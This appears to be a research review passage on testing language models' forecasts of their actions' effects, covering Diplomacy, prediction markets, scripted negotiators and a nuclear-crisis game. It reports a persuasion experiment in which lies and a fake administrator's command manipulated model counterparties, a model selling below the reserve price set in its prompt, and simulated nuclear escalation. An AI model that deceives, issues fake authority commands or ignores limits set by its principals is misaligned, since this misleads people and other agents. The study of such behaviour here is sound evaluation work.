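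When the altered orders changed the board, Qwen3-8B's forecasts of the changes had an F1 score of 44.3 when given only the agent's orders and 77.3 when given everyone's. It also forecast a change in many cases where the altered orders changed nothing, 59.6 percent of them with only the agent's orders and 29.4 percent with everyone's.

These false effects plausibly arise because Germany's orders are unknown and the model has to predict them separately for each forecast. If the first forecast includes German support and the second does not, the difference between them includes a change in Germany's behaviour that Italy's order did not cause.

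GPT-6-Sol had the opposite problem. Giving it everyone's orders raised its rate of false changes from 40.4 to 83.3 percent. At least some of this was noise. Ni and colleagues sent it 17 sets of repeated prompts at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, and its forecast changes were identical across repetitions in only three sets. The fine-tuned models gave the same answer every time in all 17. Evaluators should therefore ask a model for several forecasts per branch, because with only one they may mistake random variation for a belief about the action's effect.

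Given only the agent's orders, GPT-6-Sol was the best of the four at forecasting real changes, with an F1 score of 56.5, even though its predicted boards were exactly right much less often than Qwen3-8B's. This resembles the van seller who gets the effect of a firm offer right but both probabilities wrong. If a model wrongly predicts in both forecasts that the other players' units will stay still, that mistake can cancel out when the forecasts are compared.

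### Plans that work only inside the model

Errors in these forecasts do harm when an agent uses them to plan. Ni and colleagues used each language model as a simulator in which an agent could test a plan. DipNet chose the agent's orders and played the six opponents in the real game. A plan succeeded if the agent finished ten phases with at least as many supply centres as it started with. The agent succeeded from 65.0 percent of 500 starting positions when it played directly in the engine.

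The agent then played from the same positions inside each language model, which predicted the board after every phase. Afterwards the researchers replayed the agent's orders in the engine, with the opponents responding to the true board. The percentages of successful plans were:

| Simulator | Own orders only: inside the model | Own orders only: replayed in the engine | Everyone's orders: inside the model | Everyone's orders: replayed in the engine |
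|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 42.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8 | 41.2 | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0 | 38.0 | 18.2 | 34.2 |

When the simulator had to predict the opponents' orders, about twice as many plans succeeded inside GPT-6-Sol and the two Qwen models as in the engine. This gap mostly disappeared when the simulator was given everyone's orders. (GPT-6-Luna's 18.2 percent is low because it often failed to produce a valid board, which counted as a failed plan.) When the researchers replaced the agent with a version of DipNet further trained by reinforcement learning, its plans still succeeded more often inside Qwen3-1.7B (85.2 percent of the time) than in the engine (46.4 percent).

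One possible cause is that each simulator produced only the most likely board at each step. If each of ten phases carries a 10 percent risk of losing a supply centre, the chance of losing none is only 35 percent, but the most likely sequence still contains no losses. Ni and colleagues recommend that planners consider a distribution over the others' actions instead of a single guess.

The replay is a harder test than real use, because the agent had to follow its original orders even after the true board no longer matched the imagined one. DipNet always gives the same orders on the same board, so a perfect simulator would have scored 65 percent, and the shortfall comes from the models' errors. But a player who looked at the board after each phase and planned again could correct some of those errors. The models also never stated a probability of success. The 83.6 percent is the share of GPT-6-Sol's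 imagined games that went well, and calling it a forecast takes some interpretation.

Considering more options didn't help much either. In another experiment, the agent sampled up to ten candidate sets of orders at every movement phase, and a language model predicted the board after each. The agent then chose the set with the highest predicted value, roughly the number of supply centres it would own. With ten candidates, Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples chose almost as well as the engine when it was given the opponents' actual orders, which no player has. When the model was given only the agent's orders, the agent gained almost nothing from having more candidates. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept growing, but the real gain didn't.

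Selection alone can cause this overconfidence. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and a model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one supply centre. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 1.5 centres better than it is. With 32 plans, the average exaggeration rises to about 2.1 centres. A model that picks its favourite plan and reports that plan's forecast will therefore tend to be overconfident, even if its forecasts across all the plans have no bias. An evaluator can distinguish this effect from a general bias only by scoring the rejected plans too.

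A simulator with these faults can still be useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a small model to copy the agent's orders from successful games. Training on 1,000 games simulated by a language model worked nearly as well as training on 1,000 real ones, with success rates in later play of 43.0 and 47.5 percent. With 2,000 games of each kind, the gap was wider (47.5 and 54.0 percent).

### A market without an engine

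The other half of the study used Polymarket, where traders bet on real events and a share's price, between 0 and 1, can be read as the event's probability. Ni and colleagues mostly chose moments when a trader placed an order worth at least a tenth of the previous day's volume, and had models forecast whether the price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour.

Knowing the other traders' orders mattered less here. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5 percent of the time when given everyone's orders and 60.2 percent when given only the trader's own. GPT-6-Sol was right 54.6 and 48.5 percent of the time, respectively. For Qwen3-1.7B, the others' orders added about 22 percentage points at moments when no particular trader was acting, but only about one point when a trader had just placed a large order. Ni and colleagues suggest that the large order itself may drive the price.

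That explanation is hard to check, because nobody can rerun the market without the order. The records omit the offers waiting in the order book and some of the news that traders respond to. Someone who buys heavily just before good news breaks will seem to have raised the price, much as the firm offers in the van sellers' records seemed to persuade buyers.

As a substitute for an exact answer, Ni and colleagues removed or reversed a trader's orders in the model's input and compared the change in its forecast with the average price movement that had followed orders of that size in the training records. After a reversal, GPT-6-Luna's forecast moved in the same direction as this average in 93.6 percent of cases and GPT-6-Sol's in 84.1 percent. The fine-tuned models, which forecast actual prices better, agreed with the average only about 52 percent of the time and often predicted little or no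 response. The game engine would show which models were right in Diplomacy, but in the market the GPT-6 models may understand the effect of an order better, or they may be wrong in the same way as the average. Ni and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't establish causation.

Another weakness of real records is that models may have memorized them. Given only a market's question, event and end date, GPT-6-Luna marked the outcome as known for 81.9 percent of the resolved test markets, and was right about 97.9 percent of those. Memorization didn't obviously distort the hourly forecasts, since the model's accuracy was no lower on later markets, where it rarely marked the outcome as known. In Diplomacy, the result of an order that no one gave can't be in the training data unless someone has already computed it.

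### Opponents that don't react

Within one phase of a silent game, it is reasonable to change Italy's orders while holding the other players' orders fixed, because everyone writes in secret and nobody can respond until the orders are revealed. The other players react on the next turn, so a comparison that stops after one phase leaves their reactions out. Players also read meaning into moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game without talk in which Diplodocus, another Meta system, moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which experienced players would often read as an act of war. An engine can compute where the units end up after such a move, but it can't predict how angry the Austrian player will be.

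The ten-phase plans did allow for reactions, but only from DipNet, which never learns that a particular neighbour breaks agreements. A model could do well against DipNet by learning its habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a similar problem in an earlier program, DORA, which learned without human data and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, but played poorly in the seven-player game with anyone but copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to a style of play that conflicts with what human allies expect.

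Results from Diplomacy games without messages may not carry over to games with messages, even when the players are the same. Duffy and colleagues compared two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, under both conditions. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points higher on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory (p = 0.021). With messages, its lead was 0.65 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

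### What negotiation would add

Ni and colleagues repeated their test on 24,925 recorded games with negotiation. They gave the models the messages that the agent had sent or received in the current phase, although 44 percent of the samples had none. Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on such games, matched 18.3 percent of boards without the messages and 18.2 percent with them. GPT-6-Sol improved from 8.9 to 11.1 percent with the messages, but it also reached 10.2 percent when the researchers blanked out the text, so more than half of the gain did not come from what the messages said.

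Choosing a message to send, unlike reading old ones, requires a negotiator to forecast its effects, which can include changes to everyone's orders in the same phase. Suppose Italy asks Germany for help against Trieste. The request raises the chance of German support from 0.7 to 0.85, but Germany may pass it on, so the chance that Austria leaves Trieste without a second defender falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If the two choices remain independent, the message lowers the attack's chance of success from 0.56 to 0.51, and Italy would have done better to keep quiet. An evaluator who let Germany respond but kept Austria's behaviour fixed would calculate 0.68 and conclude that the message helped.

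Most of the tools for a better test already exist. Duffy and colleagues built a harness, a program that connects language models to the game, so that any model can play, including negotiating, without special training. It describes the board in text, lists every legal order, and passes messages between players. A model with 24 billion parameters can finish a game for about a dollar. The harness can also replay a single phase 30 to 120 times, which takes roughly an eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of whole games.

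Duffy and colleagues used these replays to study persuasion. They set up a position in which every other power saw Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to improve those relations using a particular method. They ran 20 trials of each method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and shifted relations more than twice as far.

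The persuasion study would need several changes to test intervention forecasts. The persuader would have to give its forecasts before sending the message, with separate probabilities that Germany promises support, that Germany orders it, and that Trieste falls. The study measured the attitudes that other players reported, but a Diplomacy player can profess friendship and attack on the same turn, so the evaluator should also score the orders. She would then restart twice from the saved position, with everyone's private conversations intact, sending the original message in one run and a neutral one in the other. In each run, all the other players would reply and write new orders. The neutral message matters because the results with blanked text showed that the mere presence of messages can change a model's answers.

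She would also need many runs. For a success rate near 0.56, the standard error of the difference between two branches is about 13 percentage points with 30 runs per branch and about 6 points with 120. Thirty runs per branch would be too few to reliably detect even a 20-point effect like the one in the van example.

The choice of counterparty would still affect the answer. In the persuasion study, one small model, Mistral-Small, played all six of the other powers, and a person would probably not fall for the fake command. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines how far models' negotiating tactics are from people's. The prompt also changes how a model plays. Duffy and colleagues cut the share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds from 58.9 to 24.1 percent by telling it ever more forcefully that holding a position wastes a turn. A forecast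 about how it will play might therefore be right under one prompt and wrong under another.

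## Scripted opponents and institutions

With a scripted counterparty, the evaluator knows both the rules and what the counterparty will do, whereas in Diplomacy she knows the rules but not what the other players will order. The script can represent a person, such as a seller or a listener, or an institution, such as an airline's service desk or a trade regime.

### A seller with a hidden reserve price

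Suppose a program plays a seller. Its first ask is 100, and its reserve price, the lowest it will accept, is 60. The buyer can't see the reserve. Each round, the program lowers its ask by a quarter of the gap between the ask and the reserve, giving asks of 100, 90, 82.5, 76.9 and so on. After k concessions the ask is 60 + 40 × 0.75^k. The program accepts the buyer's offer once its next ask would be at or below that offer.

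A buyer who holds at 80 gets a deal at the third concession, when the next ask would be 76.9. A buyer who holds at 65 gets one at the eighth, when the next ask would be 64.0. An offer of 60 never succeeds, because the ask approaches 60 without reaching it.

Now suppose a model is the buyer and must choose between standing offers of 80 and 65, knowing that talks end after the fifth concession. It first forecasts whether each offer would succeed in time, when the seller would accept if talks had no deadline, and what the seller would be asking after two concessions. (If the offer succeeds, the sale price is simply the offer.) The evaluator runs both branches:

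| Question | Offer of 80: forecast / result | Offer of 65: forecast / result | Effect of offering 65 instead: forecast / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale by the fifth concession | 0.9 / 1 | 0.4 / 0 | −0.5 / −1 |
| Concession at which the seller accepts | 4 / 3 | 6 / 8 | +2 / +5 |
| Seller's ask after two concessions | 84 / 82.5 | 90 / 82.5 | +6 / 0 |

The forecasts of a sale have Brier losses of 0.01 and 0.16. The timing forecasts are off by one and two concessions, a mean absolute error of 1.5. Because these errors are in opposite directions, the forecast delay from offering less is off by three concessions. The forecasts of the ask have a mean absolute error of 4.5. The model forecast that a low offer would make the seller more stubborn, but this script ignores every offer until one is high enough to accept, so the true effect is zero.

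These forecasts lead to a bad outcome despite their low average Brier loss of 0.085. If the item is worth 90 to the buyer, the forecasts give an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9 from offering 80 and 0.4 × 25 = 10 from offering 65. The model offers 65 because the expected gain is higher, but the seller rejects the offer and the model gains nothing.

Whether that was a forecasting error depends on the information available to the model. Suppose it had been given the rule and told that the reserve was equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80. Before the first concession, the best possible forecasts are 0.84 and 0.35, and offering 65 is still slightly better on average (a gain of 8.8 against 8.4), so the model forecast well and was unlucky. Once the ask falls from 100 to 90, a forecast of 0.4 is a mistake, because the model can now calculate the reserve. The drop of 10 is a quarter of the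 distance from 100 to the reserve, which must therefore be 60. If the model hasn't been told that the seller closes a quarter of the distance each time, it needs one more concession, because the drops of 10 and 7.5 together determine both the fraction and the reserve.

### A database and a policy

Institutions often follow set procedures, which makes them easier to script than people. A good example is tau-bench, a customer-service test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, with retail and airline versions. The agent under test receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. When a customer asks for something, such as an exchange or a different flight, the agent has to find out what the policy allows and make the right changes. After the conversation, software checks that the database matches what the correct actions would have produced and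 that the agent told the customer any facts the task requires. The agent can otherwise word its messages however it likes.

The tools don't enforce every rule in the policy. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, but an agent may be able to change one anyway and then fail the final check. One action therefore raises two forecasting questions, whether the booking will change and whether the result will comply with the policy.

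In tau-bench, the agent acts without stating forecasts. An evaluator could add them by asking the agent, before each change to the database, how likely an outcome is if it makes the change and if it takes an alternative. She could then try both options on copies of the current database. The same change to the same records always gives the same result. The customer is less predictable because a language model plays the part, and it may not behave like a real customer.

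### A listener who updates by a formula

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) also scripted the person in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* In their task, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener knows only five. The persuader can withhold facts but can't lie.

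The listener is a program that likes (+1), dislikes (−1) or is indifferent to (0) each of the three things. For each proposal, it multiplies these values by the effects it knows about (also +1, −1 or 0) and adds up the results, then picks the proposal with the highest total. In one game, the listener dislikes fast development and initially prefers proposal C. If it learns that A slows development and C speeds it up, it switches to A, as the persuader wants. If it also learns that B slows development and raises public trust, which it likes, it chooses B instead.

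Every game has this structure. The persuader must reveal two particular facts and keep two others back, so neither silence nor full disclosure works. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The product is highest at six facts, where it is only 7.5 percent.

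Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with several language models. The people together, and each model, played about 200 games per condition. The persuader could see what the listener knew and valued in the revealed condition, but had to ask in the hidden condition. People succeeded in 22 percent of revealed games and 29 percent of hidden ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, succeeded in 78 percent of revealed games, but in hidden games it did significantly worse than people and not reliably better than a 10 percent benchmark for chance.

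o1-preview did poorly largely because it rarely asked the listener what it knew and liked. It succeeded in 80 percent of games when it had to choose explicitly between asking and telling on each turn, and in 60 percent when it was first shown an example of a winning game. Each of these variants had only 20 games.

Neither the people nor the models stated a forecast in MindGames, and its success rates don't measure forecasting. A model might predict perfectly how a listener with known values will respond to each fact, yet lose every game in which those values are hidden because it never asks about them. A persuader can also win by luck. An evaluator could test forecasting directly by pausing the game, telling the model the listener's values, and asking which proposal the listener would choose after each possible set of disclosures. With four missing facts there are only 16 sets, and the listener's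 rule gives the correct answer for each.

This listener isn't fully scripted. The persuader writes in ordinary prose, so GPT-4o has to classify each message as revealing a fact or asking a question before the program can respond. If GPT-4o misclassifies a message, a correct forecast can look wrong. Evaluators can avoid this by restricting the persuader to a fixed menu of moves, but then they can't test how wording affects the listener.

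### Scripted rules, unscripted bargainers

Other tests script the rules of a deal but let language models do the bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had models buy and sell products, with a hidden minimum price for each seller and a hidden maximum for each buyer, both drawn at random. The models made binding offers through tools and sent persuasive messages separately, so a price mentioned in conversation could not be mistaken for an offer. Five models played both roles against each other and against themselves over 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the products, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off.

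The main measure was each side's share of the surplus, which is the gap between the buyer's maximum and the seller's reserve. In the earlier example, a buyer who values the item at 90 and pays 80 to a seller with a reserve of 60 gets a third of the surplus. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reserve on average, compared with about twice for the other models. It captured 77.0 percent of the surplus in the deals it made and closed 95.6 percent of the negotiations in which both sides could gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, captured 24.3 percent.

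Again, the models only acted and did not state forecasts. A successful high opening price may reflect a good forecast of how buyers will react, but the prompt advised every model to open aggressively, so a model could have achieved the same result by following that advice.

A model may violate a reserve price that is stated in its prompt rather than enforced in code. When no profitable deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5 percent of negotiations. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the reserve alone whether such a seller will accept an offer, but she can still calculate exactly how much each side would gain or lose from it.

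In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six invented countries trade over five years and negotiate once a year. A scripted program converts each accepted proposal into tariffs or shares of trade, rejects terms that break the rules, and carries out the rest. If an importer grants one supplier 30 percent of its market for a product, the other suppliers divide the remaining 70 percent in proportion to their previous shares. If an exporter has promised more than it can produce, the program rations its output. For example, an exporter with a capacity of 100 units and two equally ranked requests for 80 and 70 delivers about 53 and 47, or two thirds of each request.

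Countries score on an index of growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress towards import and export targets. Each language-model agent below is built on GPT-4o-mini:

| Agent | Proposals accepted (%) | Final index (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15 | 38.4 |
| Written rules | 35 | 46.9 |
| Language model with a prompt | 75 | 57.1 |
| The same, with memory of the current game | 80 | 60.2 |
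| TACTIC, which also plans, models its opponents and learns from results | 85 | 68.8 |

The agreement rate and the value of the resulting deals rank all five agents in the same order, so the results support a weaker claim than Kong and colleagues' conclusion that the agreement rate is a poor guide to value. The agreement rate does miss much of the difference in value between agents, and it can't show why a particular deal failed. A score of 57.1 is also hard to judge without knowing the best achievable score.

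TACTIC comes closest to stating a forecast. It writes down its intended outcome before negotiating and compares this with what happened after settlement. These expectations aren't probabilities, and nobody scores them. An evaluator could ask TACTIC for the probability that at least 90 percent of the agreed goods will arrive, then rerun the settlement with and without the agreement. As in Diplomacy, the comparison is exact only if the other parties' choices stay fixed.

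### Learning the script instead of people

The main objection to scripted tests is that a model may learn the script without learning anything about people. For example, TACTIC's average index rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 consecutive games, while a version that forgot its lessons after each game reached only 65.2. But TACTIC played the same countries against the same type of opponent every time, so some of the gain may come from knowledge that is useless elsewhere. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed TACTIC and the environment together, which may favour TACTIC.

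The best evidence on this comes from a follow-up to MindGames. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested o3 against the coded listener and then replaced the listener with people. In one experiment, people played the listener's part, with assigned values and a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In another, they used their own values. Afterwards, the researchers worked out what the coded listener would have chosen in the role-play conversations. These are the percentages of successful persuasion in the hidden condition:

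| Persuader | Coded listener | People playing the listener | The same conversations, with the coded listener's choice | People with their own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6 | 51 | 2 | 43 |
| Human persuaders | 29 | 34 | 2 | 37 |

An evaluator who relied on the coded listener would have concluded that o3 could hardly persuade anyone whose values it hadn't been told. But when people played the listener, o3 persuaded about half of them, while asking fewer than one question per game on average. Human persuaders had a clear lead over o3 with the coded listener, but not with human listeners. There o3 was ahead in both experiments, though chance could explain its lead in these games with hidden values.

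Across both conditions of the role-play experiment, people chose the same proposal as the coded listener would have in 61 percent of games. In 20 percent they chose a different proposal that looked equally good, and in 19 percent they chose one that served their assigned values better, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the differences. When two proposals tied, the coded listener always kept its first choice, whereas a person could switch to help the persuader without losing anything. People also volunteered information that the program gave only when asked.

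These comparisons are fairly small. The role-play results for the hidden condition rest on 43 games for o3 and 44 for human persuaders, and o3 played only 23 such games against people with their own values. Moore and colleagues also excluded many games in which the listener's first choice didn't fit the stated values. The remaining people were probably the most like the script, but even they responded very differently from it. The study shows a gap between what works on scripts and what works on people, but it only suggests a similar gap in forecasting, because nobody stated a forecast.

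An evaluator can tell a forecasting error from chance variation in the counterparty's behavior only if she knows the counterparty's response rule. Suppose a model gives an offer of 80 a 0.9 chance of success and a human seller refuses it. The forecast may have been wrong, or the seller may have been the one in ten who refuses. Even a hundred comparable sellers would estimate the true rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the evaluator would have to decide which sellers count as comparable. If she instead programs the seller to refuse an acceptable offer, such as 80, with probability 0.1, she knows that 0.9 is the correct forecast, whatever the seller does in any one trial.

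The reply is sound, but it only supports using scripts to test whether a model can infer a response rule from evidence and use it to predict the effects of its actions. The MindGames results give reason not to treat success or failure on a script as evidence of how well the model would predict people's responses.

### Hidden parameters and unseen rules

Evaluators can at least make a script harder to memorise by drawing its settings at random and hiding them, as Bergemann and colleagues did with reserve prices. A model that has only learned that a price of 80 succeeds at the third concession will fail, while one that infers the reserve from the seller's asks will still do well. Evaluators can also compute the best possible forecast at each stage, like the 0.84 and 0.35 above, and measure how far the model falls short of it.

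A model can still learn regularities that every version of a randomized game shares. In MindGames, Moore and colleagues varied the listener's values and missing facts, but revealing everything always failed and revealing the right two facts always worked. A model trained on many such games could learn to reveal exactly two facts without learning to ask what the listener wants.

A stronger remedy is to test the model on response rules it hasn't encountered. Suppose a model has practised only with sellers who close a quarter of the distance to their reserve at each concession. The new seller also has a reserve of 60 and opens at 100, but lowers its ask by 10 each round. Both sellers ask 90 after one concession, but the new one would accept a standing offer of 65 at the fourth concession and the old one at the eighth. At that point, a forecaster who considers the two rules equally likely should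 give 65 a 0.5 chance of success by the fifth concession, while a model that has learned only the old rule will give it 0. The next ask, 80 or 82.5, shows which rule applies, so the evaluator can also see how quickly the model revises its forecast.

None of these studies tested forecasts on an unseen response rule. TradeWar's nearest test was a set of shocks, which left the rules for sharing out goods unchanged. When Kong and colleagues halved an energy exporter's capacity, TACTIC's index fell by 25.3 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for the model with only a prompt. Bergemann and colleagues trained small models to imitate successful bargaining. One effect, steadier performance across cheap and expensive items, carried over to opponents absent from training. That is encouraging, but those opponents were other language models, and the result concerns bargaining rather than forecasting.

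Data on people can help evaluators choose which rules to include. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models negotiate in a board game of conquest. People accepted deals without a counteroffer 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for the models. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so an evaluator might try scripts with both rates. She should also include sellers that penalize low offers, for example by halving their next concession after an offer below 70. A model trained only on sellers that ignore low offers would forecast that such an offer has no effect on the next ask. If the original seller's first concession were halved, that forecast would be wrong by exactly 5.

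## Language models forecasting other language models

When the counterparty is a language model instead of a script, the evaluator no longer knows the exact rule that determines its responses. The counterparty may also be trying to forecast the forecaster's behavior.

### A nuclear crisis with written forecasts

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers and write a forecast of the other side's move every turn. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

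Each turn, the model first assessed the situation, including how honest its rival had been. It then forecast the rival's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it chose an action and a public signal of its intentions, which didn't have to match the action. Payne placed the 30 possible actions on a scale from −95, for complete surrender, to 1000, for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A full-scale conventional assault is 80, a first limited nuclear strike is 450, and a threat to destroy major cities is 850. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

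Measured on that scale, the forecasts had these errors:

| Forecaster | Forecasts (approx.) | Mean absolute error | Average of actual minus forecast | Within 50 points (%) | Too low by 200 points or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 85 | −6 | 66 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 97 | +43 | 59 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 180 | 149 | −55 | 51 | 8 |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its rivals showed, and Gemini expected less. Payne describes the mean absolute errors as covering the open-ended games in the main text, but the whole tournament in the table's label. The label must be right, because 650 forecasts is about two per turn over the tournament's 329 turns.

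These forecasts are hard to evaluate. Most conventional actions are 10 points apart, while neighbouring nuclear actions are 50 to 150 points apart. A forecast of a full-scale conventional assault therefore counts as within 50 points whether the rival imposes sanctions (30) or announces that it is considering nuclear weapons (125). The models also faced different rivals. About 80 of GPT-5.2's forecasts come from its game against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. If its average error in that game was 30 points, its average error against the other two models was about 124, much worse than the table suggests. Payne also doesn't give a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as assuming that the rival repeats its last move.

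### Deadlines and accidents

The worst forecasts came just before deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It had seen GPT-5.2 make nuclear threats without following through, and forecast a demonstration explosion (250). GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike (850) and won. On what turned out to be the last turn of another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of acting less aggressively than it signaled and forecast an all-out conventional effort (100). GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725), which the game escalated to all-out nuclear war (1000).

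In both cases, the forecaster extrapolated from its rival's past behaviour even though the rival's incentives had changed. A player who is behind can hold back if there is always another turn, but has little to lose on the last one. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with deadlines, while the averages of the other two models barely changed. Payne doesn't report separate forecast errors for the two kinds of game, so we can't tell how much worse the forecasts were overall when there was a deadline.

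The final escalation in Gemini's game came from an accident rule. Whenever a player takes an action of 125 or more, the game has a small chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher. Only that player learns that the change was an accident. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament. GPT-5.2 was responsible for two of the wars, after choosing 725 in one game and 950, a final warning, in the other, and having both actions raised to all-out war by accident. Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

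An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance whether to score forecasts against the rival's choice or against what actually happens. Gemini's forecast of 100 was off by 625 points as a prediction of GPT-5.2's choice, and by 900 as a prediction of what would happen. If the evaluator scores against what happens, even a forecaster who knows the rival's choice for certain should leave some probability for an accident.

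The chance of an accident is 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation is low, medium or high. This seems to be the assessment that models give along with their forecasts. If so, reporting a high risk instead of a low one makes an accident three times as likely. The forecast would then affect the outcome, as it does when a newspaper predicts a bank run.

### Forecasting a rival and forecasting its response

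None of these are intervention forecasts. Both players commit themselves before seeing the other's signal or action for that turn, so GPT-5.2's move on turn 11 could not depend on what Claude did on turn 11. In symbols,

P(rival's move now | history, do(own move now)) = P(rival's move now | history).

By design, a player's move can't affect the rival's move in the same turn. A good forecast of the rival's move still helps the player choose its own, but it doesn't show whether the player knows what a threat will achieve. A threat can only affect the rival's move on the next turn, when it appears in the rival's record of past moves.

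Using the game records as a shortcut for estimating the effect of threats may mislead in the same way as the van sellers' records did. Payne counted 285 conditional threats and found that the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. But models may make threats mainly when a crisis is getting worse, in which case their rivals might have escalated anyway.

Branching would give a better answer. Suppose a model plans a conventional assault (80) on turn 6 and is deciding whether to signal it by announcing the assault or to threaten to move nuclear weapons forward (175). It forecasts that the rival will take a nuclear-level action on turn 7 with probability 0.3 after the announcement and 0.5 after the threat. The evaluator keeps both sides' turn-6 actions fixed and has the rival play turn 7 200 times after each signal. If the rival takes a nuclear-level action in 48 runs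 (24 percent) after the announcement and 80 runs (40 percent) after the threat, the threat raised the chance by 16 points, with a standard error of about 5. The forecast effect of 20 points is consistent with that result, though both forecast probabilities look somewhat high.

The evaluator can also ask the model what the rival will do on turn 6 itself, given each signal. The two answers should be identical, because the rival hasn't seen either signal yet. A model that gives different answers has misunderstood the rules, or is treating its own choice as evidence about its rival. This check works like the placebo edits in *CivWorldBench*, except that the true effect is exactly zero.

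A signal's effect depends on the action that goes with it. The rival's record shows both, so a nuclear threat followed by a conventional assault looks like a bluff, and the 16 points in the example measure the effect of a bluff. To learn the effect of a sincere threat, the evaluator would have to branch over the action too. Some effects also take several turns to appear, so a test that stopped after one reply would miss them. The record covers the last five turns, and major breaches of a stated intention stay in it for longer. In Gemini's disastrous game, GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint by mostly acting that way for 18 turns, and the value of that reputation became clear only on turn 19.

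### Knowing what the other side wants

Models that know what the other side wants don't always negotiate better deals, even though predicting the other side well should help. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. A deal covered ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty, and each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other cared about. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored the result for each side, with 0 being as good as walking away and 1 being that side's ideal deal.

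| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors from zero, but the seller's loss is only 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. These averages seem to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's stays about the same (0.57 and 0.56). Either way, there is no sign the information helped the seller.

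Cosentino and colleagues used another model to read the negotiators' private reasoning, and found that informed negotiators soon identified the other side's main priorities correctly. This was easy, since the prompt listed them. But sellers then moved towards what buyers wanted without getting much in return. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the car's model or interior, buyers got their preferred option in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price was closely related to the first price anyone proposed, and only weakly to how much either side cared about price.

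Making the negotiators plan their trades didn't help. When Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer, the share of talks that failed among informed negotiators rose from 13 to 20 percent. Completed deals were no more efficient. They left about as much room as deals made without the requirement to make one side better off without hurting the other.

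Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models understand the other side but can't use that understanding strategically. They didn't test an intermediate step, which is predicting how the other side will reply to a particular offer. A seller can know that a buyer cares about the warranty without knowing how likely she is to accept $32,000 with an extended warranty. The sellers may have predicted replies badly, or predicted them well and conceded anyway, perhaps because developers train models to be accommodating. Researchers could find out which by asking the seller before each offer how likely the buyer is to accept it, and by branching over several possible packages. Until someone does this, a poor negotiating result is weak evidence that a model forecasts poorly.

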